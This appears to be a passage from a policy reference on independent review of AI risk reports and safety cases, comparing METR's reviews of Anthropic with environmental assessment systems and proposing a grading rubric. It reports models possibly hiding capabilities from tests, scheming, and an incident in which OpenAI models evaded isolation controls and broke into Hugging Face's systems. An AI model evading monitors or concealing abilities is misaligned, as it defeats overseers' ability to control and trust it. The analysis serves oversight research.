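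Redactions had barely mattered in the pilot report. A year later, METR had far better access, but the public could check much less of its reasoning. This may continue under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR access similar to an employee's and says METR will publish its results. Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it can't share all the relevant information publicly.

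### Prose or grades?

The five rounds of review can be condensed into a table, though METR didn't write them for that purpose.

| Review | Anthropic's rating | Does METR agree? | What METR thought of the case for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, pilot | Very low | Yes | Strong enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Very low | Yes, partly because of weeks of public use | Several weak claims |
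| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Yes, because of later evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Low | Yes, but the models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Understated the acceleration |

METR agreed every time that the risk was low. A grade for that conclusion alone would have been as uninformative as the EPA rating that nearly every project received. The reviews differ in the last column, and a rubric for the quality of the argument would be useful there. But someone else might fill in that column differently, because it reduces several pages of prose to a few words.

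Reviewers can tell Anthropic what to fix much better in prose than with a grade, such as a C for analytical rigour. METR recommended, for example, that the company use a larger sample and more detailed answer options in its staff surveys, and that it test its monitors on incidents that people had already identified. Reviewers can also use prose to explain why they accept a conclusion, which mattered in October 2026 because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion for different reasons from Anthropic's own.

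Prose reviews without grades make it hard to tell whether risk reports are improving. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of 16 claims in the pilot report and eight of 15 in the first version of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic may have argued less carefully, the same kind of evidence may have become less convincing as the models became more capable, or METR may have become stricter. Access also varied, from a light reading of one document to months of questions and internal data.

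Even the verdicts need clearer definitions. In the pilot review, METR agrees in one place that the sabotage risk is "very low" and in another that it is "low". The difference matters because Anthropic later treated a move from "very low" to "low" as a change of rating. If each level had had a written definition, METR would have had to choose between the two.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that outsiders should concentrate on verifying developers' claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

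This is a good argument against treating a high grade as proof of safety, but it is less convincing against grading itself, since a grader can mark a claim down for being vague. METR did much the same when it criticised the Opus 4.6 report for lacking falsifiable predictions. Publishing the evidence would help graders too, because several teams could assess the same material.

Nobody has yet measured whether a second team of experts would reach METR's verdicts. Two reviewers could run a first test fairly easily by filling in METR's tables separately before discussing the report. One report would not be enough to measure agreement precisely. If the reviewers gave the same rigour label to 12 of 15 claims, and chance alone would produce agreement on half, kappa would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.

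## Who reviews, when, and with what power

In May 2026, METR found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic planned some changes to the text, and nobody could require it to do more. But a planning officer who finds a quarry's environmental statement inadequate can delay the quarry. The effect of a review therefore depends partly on who commissions it, whether it comes before the decision, and what the reviewers can do when information is missing.

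### A planning authority that can refuse

In England, the authority that decides whether the quarry may open also checks the statement. Slightly simplified, the procedure is:

1. The company can ask the authority in advance which impacts the statement should cover.
2. The company submits the statement with its application. The authority publishes both and gives the public and specialist bodies at least 30 days to comment.
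3. A planning officer reviews the statement, perhaps with Lee and Colley's package, and may bring in specialists.
4. If the statement lacks information needed to judge a significant effect, the authority writes to the company for it, and the public can comment on the reply.
5. The authority decides. If the information hasn't arrived, it may refuse permission, as Lee and colleagues point out.
6. The company can appeal against a refusal, and opponents can ask a court to overturn an unlawful approval.

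The officer rarely needs to refuse, because if the company left out the quarry's annual output, supplying the figure costs it much less than waiting another month. But an authority may not ask for missing information if it wants the jobs, or if it has no ecologist to object that a newt survey was done in December, when newts are dormant. Authorities could have asked for more from the 112 English projects whose ecology chapters scored so poorly, but they gave all of them permission.

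### The Dutch commission

In the Netherlands, a separate body judges the report. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, which dates from 1987, advises on whether a report is complete and correct enough for the decision. It doesn't advise on whether the project should go ahead. It works as follows:

1. The authority asks for advice. Since 2024 it has had to do so for plans, such as one that sets out where wind farms may go, but it can choose for individual projects.
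2. The commission forms a working group of outside experts suited to the case and excludes anyone with an interest in it.
3. If the authority wants, the group first advises on what the report should cover.
4. Once the report is ready, the group reads it and often visits the site.
5. If essential information is missing, the group discusses this with the authority and recommends a supplement before the decision. It can review the supplement too.
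6. The commission publishes its advice with reasons, and the authority decides. Under Dutch administrative law, an authority that departs from advice it was obliged to obtain has to explain why.

The commission can't refuse a project. It has influence because it publishes a reasoned opinion before the authority decides. The authority has to answer that opinion, and opponents can quote it in court. The commission's experts also see many more reports than a local officer, who may deal with one quarry in ten years. The main weakness is that an authority can choose not to ask for advice on a project if it expects the advice to be unfavourable.

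### Good rules and an hour per project

India's rules provide for most of these features. A regulator checks the report against its terms of reference. An expert committee then examines the report, questions the developer and recommends either clearance with conditions or rejection with reasons, before the authority decides.

*The Need for a Robust Review System* (Rathi, 2021) found that, in practice, the regulator didn't seem to do the first check. The committee judged a presentation by the consultant who had written the report, rather than the report itself. The regulations set no criteria for the committee, which recommended clearance for almost every project.

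One expert told Rathi that committees handle eight to ten projects a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 48 to 60 minutes for each. By comparison, Lee and colleagues allow one reviewer three hours for a 50-page statement.

Much of this evidence comes from 14 of the 25 consultants Rathi approached, who have reason to blame the people who criticise their reports. But two experts who had examined over 200 reports agreed that the reports were poor. Experts also confirmed that committee members lacked time and training, and the power to reject a report is of little use to reviewers who haven't read it.

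### What the law requires of AI developers

Europe, California and New York each have rules for the largest AI developers, but none requires an official to approve a risk report before a model's release.

| Rules | What the developer writes | Who receives it | Must outsiders review? | What officials can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | A safety framework, and a report on each covered model | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Outside evaluators normally have to test the model | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines |
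| California's SB 53 | A framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of the risk from internal use | The public; the internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency services office | No, but the developer must say how far outsiders took part | Seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | No | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

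The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the main way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has to explain in its model report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The company normally sends the report by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may not read it until people are already using the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act on these reports with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

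In California, the attorney general can act if a company makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. An honest but badly argued report breaks no rule. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced most of it with a version of California's law.

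Stelling and colleagues note that lawmakers increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. This gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises. In California, a company that promises to test its monitors every month can be penalised if it misses a month, but one that says it "may consider" testing them can't be penalised for not doing so. Graders who reward firm promises, as SaferAI does, create the opposite incentive.

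In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the Californian and European rules with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal obligations. OpenAI says its internal practices go further. The framework applies to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of themselves

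At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request an external review of a risk report. As with individual projects in the Netherlands, this review happens only if someone requests it. Mowshowitz says the Trust didn't request one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report without such a request, by agreement with the company.

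METR's reviews also came late. The review of the August section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after the end of the period the report covers. On Anthropic's schedule, the next report could have been due nine days after the review. METR could influence the next report, but not the decision to use the models covered in this one.

OpenAI's rules are better timed. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to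 wider use:

1. **Research.** Staff train and test the model in an isolated environment with no internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself.
2. **Internal use.** Before the model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests whether it evades safety restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Employees can then use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code.
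3. **Release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, looks again at warnings from the internal stage and publishes a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So only people inside OpenAI or on its board can stop a model because its safety case is weak.

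A review just before release comes too late, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. Even the new review before internal use comes after training and testing have begun. Only documentation for the training run, which OpenAI proposed in September, would come early enough.

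### Reviewers who depend on an invitation

AI developers can usually choose their reviewers, unlike a quarry company, which can't choose its planning officer. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and its October arrangement with METR goes further. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, whereas it could veto publication of METR's review of the August misalignment section.

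Critics say this is still not independence, though Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

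Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR has called parts of Anthropic's reports inadequate and was invited back, so a reviewer doesn't always lose access after a critical review. But METR also depends on the companies for resources, and says they have provided access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations and research. Nobody outside the companies knows which stricter reviewers they decided not to invite.

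OpenAI's programme gives reviewers less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

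OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an assessor who has no idea that a particular engineer is worried won't know to ask for that engineer.

Companies can also change what reviewers publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's risk testing for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR says the edit left its conclusions unchanged, but those differences would have helped readers see how OpenAI responded to METR's advice. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's report, METR could at least warn readers about evidence they couldn't see, because it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used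 its power to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe near one of the tanks. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to find hazards of this kind.

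BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's design, had done most of the work on its safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, while giving the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards badly.

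The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its record of about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

QinetiQ hardly reviewed anything, though the case is sometimes described as a failure of independent review. Being a separate company from BAE wasn't enough, because QinetiQ was working for a customer who wanted the project finished, and nobody checked what its approval was based on. When a company says that outsiders have reviewed its risk report, readers therefore need to know what the outsiders read, what they tested and what they asked for but didn't get. METR's reviews include much of this information.

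The assumption behind the Nimrod safety case, that a good record shows a system is safe, is also tempting in AI. METR took some comfort from Opus 4.6's first few weeks of public use, a far shorter record than the one that misled the people responsible for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to show that a system was safe.

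### Writing to the rubric

Once people know how a document will be graded, they can write for the grader. Consultants in Rathi's study said that Indian reports focused on the prescribed structure and on how the committee would see them, and that length mattered more than content.

An AI developer, like a consultant, can respond to a criterion by doing better work or just by adding a sentence such as "We considered alternative explanations for these results." Unlike quarry consultants in 1990, AI developers can also ask a model to grade a draft and rewrite it until every item passes. Nearly every report would soon get an A under a rubric that only checks whether information is present.

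Mowshowitz makes a related point about Anthropic's August report, which explains how the company has dealt with eight pathways to catastrophe that it listed itself. Readers can learn little from this about dangers the company didn't think of. They would learn more if the eight pathways were like a held-out test, one that nobody had prepared for.

The makers of AI benchmarks have a partial remedy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps prompts in reserve to rotate in. A reviewer of risk reports could publish every criterion but choose at random, after the report is final, which claims to examine in depth, which would give the developer a reason to strengthen all of them. Suppose a report has eight claims, the reviewer examines four, and a close look always exposes a weak claim. If one claim were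 weak, the reviewer would miss it half the time, but if three were weak, the reviewer would miss all three only 7% of the time.

### What voluntary review can get

Defenders of voluntary review can reply that it already gives reviewers information that no law would. Californian officials receive a summary of the risk from internal use, but METR received unredacted text, internal documents and interviews with key employees when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. When it helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR read thousands of logs, presumably including some that an official wouldn't have known to request.

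Companies may also be more open when a bad review can't block a release. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but changed position because the company revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. If a low grade could block a release, Anthropic's lawyers would probably want it to disclose fewer failures.

This is a strong argument for keeping voluntary review, but not for relying on it alone. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite reviewers, and a company that has been open for years can stop when a model is especially valuable or the findings are especially bad. In the White House accord that Anthropic signed in 2026, companies only pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

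A planning authority can refuse permission because information is missing, so it doesn't depend on goodwill in this way. AI reviewers can't refuse permission, but they can publicly decline to endorse a claim when the developer withholds the evidence for it.

Reviewers could also state how much access they had. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote AI auditing. It has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research. If each verdict came with a level, readers could tell a reviewer who called the risk low after a week with the public report from one who said the same after months inside the company.

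## How a rubric for safety cases and risk reports could be built

The rubric below is meant to combine METR's attention to the argument with the marks of a scoring scheme. It is this reference's own illustrative proposal, and nobody has used it yet. It draws on the environmental schemes, reviews of AI documents and research on safety cases in older industries.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

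Engineers often divide a safety case into three parts. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this model can't hide its actions from the monitors". *Evidence*, such as test results, supports the lowest-level claims. An *argument* is the reasoning from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

Many arguments also need a *side-claim*, a condition under which the reasoning holds. The step from "the tests found no dangerous abilities" to "the model has none" needs the side-claim that the model wasn't holding back. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, say these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, so it helps to list them separately.

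Google DeepMind published a fairly clear example in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. Slightly simplified, the case goes like this:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the stealthiest humans. It would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
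2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a critic has to challenge at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

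The reviewers cited two accidents against the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither required stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed. CrowdStrike is the better example, because the reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both were accidents, but a saboteur could presumably make a change that looked like one.

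On the second step, the reviewers assessed what the tests measured separately from what DeepMind concluded. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it would lack stealth ability in real use.

They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, which made the faults easier to find. A rubric has to allow for this, because if reviewers only counted faults, a developer could improve its marks by being vague.

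### Fallacies

One way to help reviewers judge an argument is to tell them what bad arguments look like. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups for engineers without training in logic. Several are relevant to AI:

- **Arguing from ignorance** means supporting a claim by pointing out that there is no evidence against it. This is acceptable only after a thorough search for such evidence. METR had a similar worry about Claude Opus 4.6, because tests that found no dangerous goals might have been unable to find them.
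- **Oversimplification** means relying on a model of the system, such as an artificial test, without showing that it matches the real thing.
- **Fallacious composition** means concluding that a whole system is safe because each part is, without considering how the parts interact.

Before the team wrote the list, two of its members separately read three real safety cases. One was the case that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. One reader flagged 15 fallacies in it and the other 18, but they agreed on only four.

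This overstates the disagreement in one way, because the argument repeated one faulty inference many times, and one reader flagged every instance while the other stopped after the first few. That inference accounts for 15 of the 29 fallacies they found between them. But it also understates the disagreement, because both readers found at most one of the other 14. In both cases, they had only their general knowledge of fallacies to guide them.

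Greenwell and colleagues' paper has no evidence that the list helps reviewers, though they planned trials to find out. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking because they thought it unlikely to appear explicitly. Reviewers of AI companies may want to add wishful thinking, and the list is designed to be easy to extend.

In the proposed rubric, the fallacies are prompts for the reviewer, not separate criteria. A fault that occurs 15 times counts once, and the mark depends on how much it weakens the argument.

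### Defeaters

Engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case a *defeater*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons a claim can't be true, from undermining defeaters, which are reasons the evidence may be wrong. A third kind, undercutting defeaters, are reasons to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim.

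Claim 1 in Anthropic's August 2026 report, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, could be challenged in all three ways. A log showing that a model had skilfully hidden an attack from the monitors would rebut it. A bug in the test scoring would undermine the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's objection, that a model with such capabilities might recognise a test and hide them, undercuts the inference from poor test results to poor ability.

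Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires someone to answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. To its credit, DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case. But according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

A reviewer can keep a list of defeaters that records the step each one affects, the developer's answer and whether the doubt is still open. The developer then knows what to fix, and two reviewers can compare their lists item by item. Some doubts will matter much more than others, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) proposes a way for developers to decide which to investigate first.

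### Why not calculate a confidence score?

A reviewer could also estimate the probability that each claim is true and calculate confidence in the conclusion from these estimates. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 such methods and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. The other three aren't necessarily better, because they lacked a worked example to test in the same way.

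Bloomfield and Rushby discuss one of these examples. An engineer starts 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. If confidence in the list drops to 0.01%, the method still gives 86.4%, although the engineer now has almost no idea what the hazards are.

Other methods make nearly every long argument look weak. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, multiplying the probabilities gives only 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended this calculation but now use it only in special cases.

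The reviewer's estimates may not be stable either. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same conclusion again, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that numbers are useful if reviewers check the logic first. Reviewers would then never score an argument that contains a hopeless claim, and they could use the numbers to find the weakest claim in an argument that passes. This is a good defence of their method, but a published score would probably attract more attention than the logic check. Barrett, Fox and Krook found it difficult to quantify confidence in a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, though the attempt could improve the case.

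The rubric therefore uses a few marks, each defined in words. Words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. So one of the criteria below is that a developer should define ratings such as "low".

### The proposed rubric

The rubric has 14 criteria in six areas. Reviewers give two marks for each criterion, one for whether the document reports the information and one for whether that information supports the developer's claim.

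| Area | Criterion | Is it reported? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1. Scope and system** | 1a. System | Models covered, their tools and access, and who uses them | Did the developer test the system that people actually use? |
| | 1b. Decision and duration | The decision that the document informs, and what would make it out of date | Would the argument hold for the whole period? |
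| **2. Threat models and claims** | 2a. Definitions | The harm in question, and what ratings such as "low" mean | Could later evidence prove the claim wrong? |
| | 2b. Pathways | The pathways to harm, and how the developer looked for them | Do they cover the serious pathways on the reviewers' own list? |
| **3. Capability evidence** | 3a. Relevance | The tasks, and how they relate to the harm | Would a model that fails these tasks also fail at causing the harm? |
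| | 3b. Full ability | Prompts, tools, and checks for deliberate underperformance | Did the tests bring out what the model can do? |
| | 3c. Strength | Results, sample sizes and precision | Is the evidence strong enough for the level of risk claimed? |
| **4. Safeguard evidence** | 4a. Coverage | Where each safeguard runs, and any exemptions | Does it run everywhere the argument needs it? |
| | 4b. Effectiveness | The attacks that testers tried, and how many succeeded | Would it stop enough of the harm? |
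| **5. The argument** | 5a. Reasoning | The steps from the evidence to the conclusion | Does each step follow? |
| | 5b. Counter-evidence | Incidents, contrary results and known doubts | Does the developer answer the strongest ones? |
| | 5c. Uncertainty | Confidence in the conclusion, and the weakest parts of the case | Does the stated confidence match the evidence? |
| **6. Disclosure and redactions** | 6a. Means of checking | Sources and methods, and what outsiders examined | Could an outsider check the main claims? |
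| | 6b. Redactions | The kind of material removed, and why | Does the conclusion stand without it, or has an independent reviewer confirmed it? |

Several criteria come from problems reviewers have already met. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Gmail and Android (1a). DeepMind's safety case covered a model's immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind didn't tie this limit to anything measurable (1b). Developers are also trying to improve planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful but would invalidate the case. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition (2a).

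Criterion 4a is a response to the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor traffic. Anthropic might have checked its filter coverage if it had known that reviewers would ask for a full list of exemptions and for logs showing that the filters ran on all other traffic.

For criterion 6b, a developer could follow the example of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report begins with a short statement that its redactions omit nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

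Like Lee and colleagues, who wanted as few criteria as possible, this rubric keeps the number low, at 14. They also wanted criteria that people without specialist training could use. This rubric doesn't meet that aim, because judging whether tests brought out a model's full ability requires knowing a lot about AI models.

### Why each criterion gets two marks

The air traffic case contains an example of reported information that doesn't support the claim. One of its claims was that there was sufficient evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and it listed four statements in support. Greenwell and colleagues found that only one was relevant. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the training would work. A reviewer might give this a 3 for reporting and a 1 for support.

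If reviewers give a report a single mark, one might give it a 3 for its thoroughness and another a 1 for its logic, so they would appear to disagree even if they had noticed the same things. If they mark thoroughness and logic separately, they can agree on both, or readers can see where they differ.

Two marks also show what the developer should do next. A 1 for reporting means it should publish more of what it knows. If the reporting mark is 3 and the support mark is 1, more detail won't help, and the developer needs better evidence or a weaker claim.

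The reporting marks don't count towards the overall result. If they did, a developer could compensate for a bad argument by describing it thoroughly.

### Anchors for one criterion

Each mark runs from 0 to 3, and 2 is the lowest passing mark. There are only four marks because reviewers find middle grades hard to tell apart, and an even number leaves no neutral mark in the middle. Unlike in Lee and Colley's scheme, each criterion would have its own anchors. Those for criterion 3c, the strength of the capability evidence, could be:

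| Mark | Is it reported? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The document gives the result, method, sample and possible answers or scores, and says what result would have changed the conclusion | The evidence fits the stated level of risk and rules out the next level up, even allowing for likely errors |
| 2 | It leaves out a detail that probably wouldn't change a reader's view | The evidence fits the stated level, but a large error could mean that the next level up is correct |
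| 1 | It omits or misstates a detail that readers need in order to judge the result | The evidence points in the right direction but fits much higher levels of risk almost as well |
| 0 | It gives a conclusion without the result behind it | The evidence says nothing about the level of risk, or points the other way |

A fault METR described in its May 2026 review is a good test of these anchors. In the February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic still used the answers to support its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

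If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 30%, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, but so would 16 employees who thought it was 0.1%. The survey can't distinguish between these groups, so the evidence gets a 1 for support. It gets more than a 0 because many high answers would have been a warning, and their absence is slightly reassuring.

A stricter reviewer could still argue for a 0. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It didn't contact those who had given the lowest answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. A reviewer who trusts the first answers more than the revised ones would see evidence pointing the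 other way.

The original text gets a 1 for reporting because METR found that it counted one missing answer as a no. In its updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct this and had no other complaint about how the company presented the evidence, so the corrected text gets a 2. The support mark stays at 1 because Anthropic had only described the same weak evidence more accurately. A single grade might have made the corrected report seem more convincing.

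METR's suggestions also show how the company could earn a higher mark for support. METR proposed adding an answer such as "<1% chance" and wording the questions more neutrally. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". A better survey might get a 2, but a 3 would probably require another kind of evidence, such as an experiment, because METR doubts that employees can estimate these probabilities well.

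### "Could not judge" and "not applicable"

Reviewers can also answer "not applicable" or "could not judge" instead of giving a mark. "Not applicable" means the argument doesn't need the item. For example, the criteria on safeguards don't apply if a developer argues only that its model is too weak to cause harm. "Could not judge" means the item matters but the reviewer lacks the access or expertise to mark it.

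METR came across the second problem in May. Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but didn't investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. In its table, METR rated its agreement with a closely related claim as "uncertain". A reader can't tell from that word whether the reviewers studied good evidence on both sides or couldn't study the evidence.

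When reviewers lack expertise or access, they should record which, so that organisers and developers know how to respond. The organisers can find someone with the missing expertise, for example a biologist, and the developer can show reviewers more if they lacked access.

If a document neither gives a piece of evidence nor mentions that it exists, the reviewer gives a support mark of 0. If the developer says the evidence exists but withholds it, the reviewer writes "could not judge". This fits the advice of Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues that developers with confidential evidence should say so, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

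Developers might then be tempted to withhold weak evidence to avoid a low mark. To prevent this, a document can't pass while an essential area contains a "could not judge" mark. Its overall result is "undetermined" instead, which the developer can change by giving someone access to the evidence.

### One zero can fail a document

The mark for an area is the lowest support mark in it. Suppose a risk report gets the following marks:

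| Area | Mark |
| --- | --- |
| Scope and system | 3 |
| Threat models and claims | 3 |
| Capability evidence | 3 |
| Safeguard evidence | 3 |
| The argument | 0 |
| Disclosure and redactions | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.5** |

The report averages 2.5, halfway between adequate and excellent, but it fails under the essential-item rule. It scored 0 for the argument, an essential area, and a document needs at least a 2 in every essential area. A 0 for the argument means that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, however good the evidence is.

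Averages also depend on how finely someone divides the criteria. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case with two claims, one at 95% confidence and the other at 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak claim is as weak as before. They call the example contrived because dividing a set of tests into ten parts should reduce confidence in each part. That is a fair reply for evidence, but it doesn't solve the problem for a rubric. Ten easy criteria can all get a 3, so whoever writes the list could raise the average by adding easy criteria.

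The essential areas are:

- threat models and claims, and the argument, for every document;
- capability evidence, if the conclusion depends on what the model can't do;
- safeguard evidence, if the conclusion depends on the safeguards.

Reviewers should decide which of the last two apply before they mark anything. Otherwise they may decide an area didn't matter after seeing how badly the document did on it. In the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic relied on both, so both would be essential. If a developer shows that either one would be enough alone, the document needs to pass only one.

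Scope and disclosure aren't essential, because a serious failure in either usually affects other areas. For example, if a developer doesn't say which system it tested, reviewers will have trouble judging whether the tests were relevant. When the public version of a report is heavily redacted, a reviewer with the full version may reasonably pass it, but everyone else can see from the low disclosure mark that they have to rely on that reviewer.

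The choice of essential areas is open to argument, as it was with environmental statements. The rule is also strict. The February section on automated research would fail on capability evidence because of the survey, and perhaps most current reports would fail in at least one area. Readers would then learn very little from a "fail", so reviewers should publish all six area marks and the list of open defeaters with the overall result.

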